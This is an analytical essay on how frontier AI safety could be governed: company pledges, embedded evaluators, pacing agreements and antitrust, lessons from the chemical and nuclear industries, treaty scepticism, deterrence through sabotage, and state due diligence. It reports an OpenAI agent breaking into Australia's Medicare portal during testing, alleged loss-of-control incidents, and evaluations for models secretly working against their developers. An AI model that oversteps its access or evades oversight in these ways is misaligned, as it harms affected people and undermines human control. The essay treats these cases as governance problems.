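A few companies build nearly all frontier models, and they could agree on safety among themselves regardless of which international bodies their governments join. Supporters argue that an agreement among companies needs few signatures and no ratification, and that companies learn of new dangers before any government does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions faced with AI to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree.

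AI companies have made joint promises quickly. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East announced shared safety commitments in Seoul. The Council of Europe had adopted its AI convention four days earlier, but no state had yet ratified it. However, a company that learns of a danger first does not always report it promptly, as OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach showed.

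Companies, like source states, pay for precautions that mostly protect other people. With a joint arrangement, careful companies lose fewer customers to their rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees safety as each company's own responsibility. He says in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* that a company should not release a product if it lacks confidence in the product's safety. That rule would not have covered the Medicare breach, which involved an unreleased model.

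### What companies have promised each other

Companies that signed the Seoul text, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promised to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable and to explain how they will stay below it. If a company cannot keep a model's risk below that level, it must not develop or deploy the model. Signatories also promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Each company sets its own risk threshold and decides whether it has crossed it, so a company can keep its promise to stay below the threshold by choosing one it never expects to reach.

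In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, made similar promises through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. The Chinese text includes no promise to name a level of risk at which a company would stop. The World Internet Conference experts want countries to coordinate how they verify safety commitments, so that outsiders can compare companies and track them over time. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to that work, although the experts do not speak for those companies.

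A company that finds a flaw in its own model has reason to suspect the same flaw in its rivals' models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to share, but outsiders cannot tell whether a member has withheld something. All six companies were American, so the agreement did not provide for warning Chinese developers about flaws that their models might share.

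### Whether companies kept their promises

The most detailed evidence concerns eight promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies against a rubric, using only what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores measure whether outsiders can confirm that a company kept its promises, so a company that guards its models well but says nothing about it would also score zero.

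Twelve of the 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores measure the quality of the frameworks rather than compliance with the Seoul commitments, which a weak framework can still satisfy.

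Vague wording also makes it hard to establish that a company has broken a promise. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published safety information about it roughly three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians called this a breach of the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honoring the commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

Companies can withdraw promises too. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.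 Anyone who accepts Anthropic's reasoning should expect other unilateral pledges to fail when keeping them would put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Seven months later, Anthropic made a promise that outsiders could check. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, committed the company to admitting permanent outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators will follow models through training, speak directly to employees, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.

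METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, received the widest access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has less access and needs approval to publish.

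METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's. The blogger thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

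OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

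Both companies choose their evaluators, and funding is another problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly, though it wants pooled or government funding in the long term. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In September, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier companies.

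The nearest deadline for outside checks comes from the White House Accord. On 3 December its six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. How much other countries benefit from such checks depends largely on whom an evaluator may tell. Someone with METR's access might have found the Medicare breach within days, but Australia would have benefited only if that person was allowed to warn an affected government.

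### Slowing down together

Evaluators can report how fast a company is developing AI without slowing it down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to being monitored but made any slowdown depend on others. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would allow alignment research to greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Democratic governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian ones, while restricting China's access to chips and preventing rivals from using models' outputs to copy them.

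The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how a limit might work. A model that could exploit software flaws on its own more often than an agreed rate would have to pass alignment checks before its developer trained it further or released it. Companies could also limit training compute or the use of AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement). Amodei compared a limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and thought such a limit was barely possible.

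On 30 November Amodei published a second part, in which he asks Congress to set the limit. He proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build its successors. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

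The length of the wait matters most if AI makes the rest of the work very fast. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build a model with its predecessor's help. A 14-day wait makes each cycle 12% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the company could complete 15 cycles a year with the short wait but fewer than four with the long one. A waiting period therefore caps the number of generations in a year, however good the automation becomes, but it does not cap how much each generation improves. Companies could also keep using older models during the wait, and they would have an incentive to describe research on capabilities as safety work.

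Anthropic did later slow down alone. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese companies is rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One company's delay mostly gives its rivals time to catch up, which is the argument for a joint limit.

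Companies would also need a way to measure the pace of AI development. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, has improved over time. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it asked other developers to do the same and proposed using perplexity as a measure for pacing. Such figures could reveal a sudden jump, but a model's ability to predict text is only loosely related to its ability to do harm.

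Critics suspect a commercial motive. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a constraint Anthropic places on itself becomes a competitive advantage once governments impose it on everyone else. That worry is fair for evaluators and audits, whose costs weigh more on small companies, but it applies less to the waiting period, which would restrain only companies whose models advance the frontier. The urgency of Amodei's plan also depends partly on his forecast that rogue agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, and Il Foglio notes that he does not explain how he reached it.

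### How competition law limits the companies

The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as price fixing and agreements solely to limit output, without considering their benefits, and judge others by weighing benefits against harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could put an agreement to pace AI development in the first group, where a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. An agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable would carry much less legal risk. Companies can also decide individually to admit evaluators or delay their own models.

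Amodei acknowledged that some coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his plan within hours. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. A colleague of his revealed that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

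On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for triple damages, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and cites the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Google's releases that autumn make such an agreement harder to believe, but a lawsuit can discourage companies from talking even if it fails.

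Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies oppose an antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Others think existing law can already separate narrow safety cooperation from collusion, a position that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents for debate. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have backed a bill that would exempt sharing information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. The exemption would help the Frontier Model Forum but would not permit an agreement on the pace of AI development.

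An American waiver would also leave foreign competition law in force. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. European regulators might see a pacing agreement differently, because AI companies would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back one that protects people. The companies would still want to know how regulators would treat the agreement before signing it.

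A law like the one in Amodei's second essay avoids the problem, because companies would be obeying a limit rather than agreeing on one. It would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. But the proposal would no longer be a private arrangement that can cross borders quickly, since Congress would have to pass the law and it would not cover Chinese developers. thezvi quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

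### What chemicals and nuclear power suggest

Two other industries set up joint safety programmes after disasters, with different results. The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. In its early years, the programme did not require outside inspections of members' plants, and the association did not expel members for ignoring the codes.

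King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using government data on toxic releases from thousands of plants between 1987 and 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox argue that a company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and do little, because nobody punished it. The companies that joined differed from those that stayed out, so the programme may not have caused the slower improvement, but there was no sign that it made members cleaner.

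Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, may have worked better against accidents than against pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If AI companies behave the same way, they will cooperate more readily to prevent the theft of their models than to prevent harm to strangers abroad.

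American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include engineers from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives hear how their plants compare with others', and insurers consider the grades when setting premiums. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then criticised the management to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left early in 1988.

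Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer after 1980. However, the regulator tightened its rules at the same time, and every operator belonged to INPO, so researchers could not compare members with non-members. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore of a weaker kind than the evidence that Responsible Care did not, although the Peach Bottom case shows how INPO could put pressure on a negligent company.

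The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended peer inspection across borders in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, and included American and Soviet operators. No common regulator or insurer backs it. The Japanese company TEPCO was a member when its Fukushima plant failed in 2011. WANO's members then agreed to more frequent reviews, normally every four years.

| Feature | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | WANO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
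|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Not required | Teams that include other operators' staff | Teams from several countries | Evaluators that the company chooses |
| Who sees the results | Mainly the company | Fellow chief executives, insurers and the regulator | Mainly the operator and WANO | The public, after redactions |
| Cost of a poor result | Little | Higher premiums and pressure on managers | Pressure from peers | Bad publicity |
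| Regulator that can stop operations | For breaches of environmental law | Yes | Depends on the country | None at US federal level; the EU can withdraw a model from its market |

INPO combined inspection with consequences, but AI companies have begun to supply only inspection. Lawsuits may add some consequences. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. INPO also had the advantage that most American nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI would learn a direct rival's secrets, so AI companies need outside evaluators instead of peers.

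Nuclear operators also knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI companies share some of that fear. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body even before Amodei's first essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they plan to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA has power because a government commission supervises it and the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join, so an expelled broker loses its business. The AI body would start without government oversight, late in 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.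 Unless governments or large customers require membership, a company that dislikes a ruling could leave.

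## The case against international regulation

Opponents of international regulation could accept most of the company arrangements just described, because a company can leave them. They object to giving an outside authority power over how their country develops AI. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its "bad elements" needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

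His government has still made agreements with China. In September it agreed to open an incident channel, and according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on the day of the speech to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement limits what American companies may build or lets anyone else inspect them, so both are compatible with the speech, but a treaty like MIRI's would not be.

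Some people go further than Trump and oppose even mandatory testing at home and controls on chip exports. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe this "hands-off" camp in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They reject its position and would accept agreements that states can verify, but they supply much of the reasoning that opponents of treaties rely on.

### A rival may sign and cheat

Armed forces want many of the capabilities that a treaty would ban, such as hacking and the ability to operate without supervision. Each government therefore has a motive to keep developing them in secret and a reason to suspect its rival of doing the same. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification "toothless". The argument is stronger for AI than for most weapons because a state that falls behind may never have time to catch up, whereas a country that catches its rival breaking a naval treaty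 can build more ships.

Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies and −100 if the rival cheats undetected. If having no treaty is worth 0, the state should sign only if the chance of undetected cheating is below about 9%, which few intelligence agencies could guarantee.

The argument's weak point is that it values refusing to sign at zero. A state that refuses still faces an unrestrained rival and the accidents that a race makes more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also raises the risk of escalation between states. If the expected value of the race is −20 instead of zero, the state should sign as long as the chance of undetected cheating is below about 27%. Much of the dispute over cheating is therefore about how dangerous the race is.

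Better checks would also make cheating less likely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores using mechanisms built into chips to assure one state that another's AI development will not undermine its nuclear deterrent. The state receiving the assurance would still have to believe that the mechanisms worked and that there were no secret stocks of chips without them. Cheating is hardly a concern with a shared form for reporting incidents, since a country that ignored the form would gain no decisive lead.

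### A lead can buy time for safety

One argument against international regulation is that an agreement that brings rivals level makes everyone less careful. A developer that is 12 months ahead can spend six months on testing and still finish first, which is impossible with a lead of one month. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a close race might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

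Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. They place that decision after Germany's defeat, when the pressure had eased. But Compton's memoir dates his conversation with Robert Oppenheimer to the summer of 1942, when American scientists still feared a German bomb. If he is right, the case is evidence that people can be careful during a race.

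Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is better evidence for the argument, since the company said it would no longer pause without a significant lead. But a national lead over China does not give any one American company time to spare, because only a few months usually separate it from its American competitors. Congress could use the national lead to require longer testing from every company, but Trump opposes binding rules at home too. Someone who wants a lead for the sake of safety should therefore support domestic regulation, even if they oppose a treaty.

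A large lead may also provoke the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a government-led American project to build superintelligence first, because China would be more likely to attack the project than to wait for the result.

### Protecting technology and controlling chips

Opponents of international regulation accept cooperation that protects the lead. On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump's speech, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All ten belong to Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative that Washington and six partners launched in December 2025, according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies* (2025).

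The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full, records a "common understanding" that sensitive technology needs protection if its theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The understanding also covers the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, including ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed would deal with AI security and resilience.

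The declaration is a non-binding commitment with no list of banned exports, no deadlines and no penalties. China's foreign ministry still objected to closed and exclusive blocs in AI, according to Sky News Arabia. An editorial in the UAE newspaper The National welcomed the declaration as part of a wider effort that would need multinational regulation, which Trump rejected in Shenzhen.

The governments that signed the declaration may therefore want different things from it. Australia and the United States both signed, but the text targets hostile actors and would not have required OpenAI to test its agent more carefully.

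Export controls have legal force under national law, and governments coordinate them by adopting similar rules. In October 2023, for example, the United States widened its controls on chipmaking equipment in an apparent attempt to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. The Commerce Department had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. The department's November 2026 rule reverses much of that advice.

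In the table, "restricted companies" are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. TPP, or total processing performance, is the department's measure of a chip's computing power.

| Measure | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Declaration | Nothing specific | Nobody legally; ten governments made the promise | None needed |
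| Remote-access licence | Advanced chips for any foreign data centre that gives restricted companies more than 12 million TPP | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators, including foreign ones | Systems that only recommend products or content, if reported |
| Five-country licence | Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Suppliers and anyone who transfers the chips | Recipients with US headquarters, if suppliers report monthly |

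The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in about 46 days, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than four years. The rule therefore allows substantial work without a licence but makes the largest training runs impractical. Operators that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers access through intermediaries, including customers that train models for restricted companies.

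A court may strike down at least part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Trump's objection to outside control, because a data centre in Singapore must comply with it although Singapore had no vote on it. The US government released the rule the day after Singapore signed the declaration.

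Chip controls can slow a rival, but they do not make the leader's models safer. They also give the rival a reason to make its own chips. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If controls fail to hold a rival back, Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on the threat of sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so the rivals have a motive to disable the project first. Knowing this, each state would refrain from rushing for dominance, even without a treaty.

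The threatened attacks would escalate in steps. A state would begin with spying and then secretly tamper with training. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat is credible because large data centres are easy to find and very expensive to bury.

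The threat works only if each side can see what the other is building, can disrupt it, and knows roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to avoid fortifying data centres, build them far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from reckless governments and terrorists. They recommend inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. Several of these conditions would require agreements between rivals, so deterrence is only partly an alternative to arms control.

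Seeing what a rival is building may be the hardest condition to meet. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and still miss a better training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Spies could also misread a stockpile of chips for a national cloud service as a rush to build superintelligence, which could provoke an attack.

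Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without their proposals. They are right, but a policy of attacking early makes each mistake more harmful. Their argument for inspections is stronger, since a state might accept them if it believed secrecy would invite sabotage.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis doubts that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the trigger. But companies automate research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, and by the time it crossed, it might have little left to do. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, expect the final stage to take months or years. They add that vague limits can deter, as the United States deters attacks on its power grid without saying exactly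 which would bring a nuclear response.

Abecassis also expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI developers can restore an earlier saved version of a sabotaged model. Suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 100. A state that weighs only these figures would be deterred if sabotage had more than a 90% chance of stopping the project. If the attacker would also do 40 worth of damage elsewhere whenever it stopped the project, the required chance would fall to about 64%. Abecassis therefore fears that a weak ability to sabotage would push states towards threatening wider war.

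Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if it only delays a rival, because the rival must spend money on protection and governments can use the delay to negotiate. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that deterrence will be temporary, as better hardware and training methods make projects harder to police. On both accounts, governments would eventually need something to replace deterrence.

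### Defence at home

A government cannot always stop harm at its source, because the attacker may be unknown, the foreign government may refuse to help, or the model may already be on thousands of computers. Defences at home work without anyone else's consent. If Services Australia had closed the flaw in the Medicare portal, it would have kept out both OpenAI's agent and any criminal who tried the same method.

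Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, have argued for resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries compete over the benefits of AI that remain after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. A country that recovers quickly could therefore gain more than one with slightly better models. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict and avoiding an all-out race by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

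None of this requires a government to reject agreements. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a RAND project, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

A country's own defences are weakest where attacking is much easier than defending. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in both bioterrorism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Defenders also need information from abroad. Australia, for example, could not fix the Medicare flaw until OpenAI reported it. Poorer countries would be even less likely to find such flaws themselves.

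Better defences in the source state can even leave other countries worse off. In the earlier example, the source state adopts a precaution that costs 2 because it saves 3 at home, and foreigners gain 7. If home defences had already halved the state's expected harm, the precaution would save it only 1.5, so it would not adopt the precaution and foreigners would lose the gain of 7.

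## What existing law requires of the state where a harm begins

A state that lets its companies endanger people abroad may already be breaking international law. Customary law, the set of rules that states generally follow and accept as binding, applies without a treaty. It requires due diligence, which means taking reasonable care that activities under a state's control do not seriously harm other states. Custom binds every state, as Foster points out in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, so the United States still has customary duties on climate change even though it left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. If the due diligence duty covers AI, a new agreement only has to supply details; otherwise, a country in Australia's position has little law to rely on.

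### From a smelter to the climate

The rule grew out of a dispute over air pollution from a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter damaged crops, trees and soil in Washington State, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. In 1935 the two governments agreed to send the dispute to three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian. The United Nations reprints their awards as *Trail Smelter Case* (1941). The arbitrators awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938, and in 1941 they held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, to cause injury by fumes in another state "when the case is of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. They also set limits on the smelter's emissions that varied with the weather.

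Trail Smelter is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed to pay for earlier damage. In 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, stated the broader principle that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Lawyers who apply this duty to cyberattacks often start from that case because it did not concern pollution.

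The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) shows that a state can breach the procedural part of the duty without breaching the rest. On 9 October 2003, Uruguay approved a pulp mill on the river it shares with Argentina, but it did not notify Argentina until 18 days later. It did much the same with a second mill. The court found by 13 votes to one that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate under a 1975 treaty between the two countries. By 11 votes to three, it found no breach of the duty to prevent pollution, because Argentina had not proved that the mill in operation harmed the river. The court declared the procedural breach but awarded Argentina no compensation, and the mill stayed open.

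In July 2025 the court applied the duty to greenhouse gases in an advisory opinion. It rejected the argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another. An advisory opinion does not bind states, but it carries great weight with other courts. This one concerns environmental harm, so it is more useful for working out how careful a state must be than for deciding whether the duty covers AI.

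The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, drafted the fullest list of duties in its articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, records that the General Assembly "took note" of them. States have not turned them into a treaty, so a government can dispute any article that goes further than customary international law.

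### What the source state has to do

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) require a state to approve a risky activity before it begins, and any major change to it. US federal law did not require OpenAI to get a licence before it tested an agent with internet access. If the articles apply to such tests, the lack of a licence requirement is the clearest way the United States fell short of them in the Medicare case.

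The state must base its approval on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. In Pulp Mills, the court said general international law requires such assessments for industrial projects that may do significant harm across a border, but it let each state decide what they must cover. A company's own tests might therefore be enough if a regulator required and reviewed them. For the Medicare agent, the assessors would have had to consider which outside systems it could reach and whether anyone would notice if it broke into one.

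If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to suffer it, and normally wait up to six months for their reply before deciding whether to allow the activity. Those countries can ask for changes but cannot veto the activity. The source state may withhold trade secrets and information vital to its security, as long as it cooperates in good faith.

Uruguay argued that the river commission it ran with Argentina had already heard about the mills from the companies building them. The International Court of Justice held that information from companies could not replace the notice Uruguay itself owed. The court was interpreting a 1975 treaty between the two countries, and no such treaty covers AI incidents between the United States and Australia. But if customary international law imposes a similar duty on the US government, OpenAI's email to Services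 Australia did not fulfill it.

Advance notice is harder to apply to AI agents than to a shared river. Uruguay knew which country was on the other bank, but an agent on the open internet could reach a server almost anywhere. A six-month wait before each test would also be impractical when only a few months separate the leading American developers. The climate opinion suggests a way around these problems by letting states assess similar activities together under a general procedure. A government could assess a class of agent tests, tell other states what safeguards it required, and give individual notice only of unusually dangerous tests.

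Once an emergency occurs, the articles require the source state to warn affected states without delay. A separate treaty requires prompt notice of nuclear accidents, but no such treaty exists for AI. A government cannot warn others of an emergency it does not know about, so it also needs to require companies to report to it. In the Medicare case, Australia's complaint against Washington would therefore mainly be that the United States had no law requiring such reports.

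Due diligence includes all these steps and also requires a state to enforce its rules. The duty concerns conduct, so a state that took every reasonable precaution has not broken it merely because harm occurred. A state must take more care when the possible harm is worse or more probable, and when it has more money and expertise. The court called the standard for climate change "stringent" because the scientific evidence of the risk was so strong. The UN's AI panel is less certain about several frontier risks. That would probably make the standard for AI less demanding, although the United States has more means than any other country to meet it.

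The court also said that non-binding standards can help determine how much care a state must take, which gives the voluntary arrangements already described some legal importance. If most developers monitored training runs in real time, as OpenAI says it now does, a government that let a developer skip this monitoring would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

### Why a government can answer for a private company

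OpenAI's staff do not work for the US government, and their acts do not count as the government's just because the company is American. The state's own breach would be its failure to regulate the company. The climate opinion applies this reasoning to private companies' emissions, and the smelter at Trail was also privately owned. Australia would have to identify something the United States should have done, such as requiring companies to contain agents during tests or report intrusions.

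The United States could answer that it relied on voluntary commitments. Those commitments would probably be too little for a serious risk if no official checked them, because the court described due diligence as a system of laws, procedures and enforcement. The answer would be stronger if officials had examined OpenAI's containment and found it adequate.

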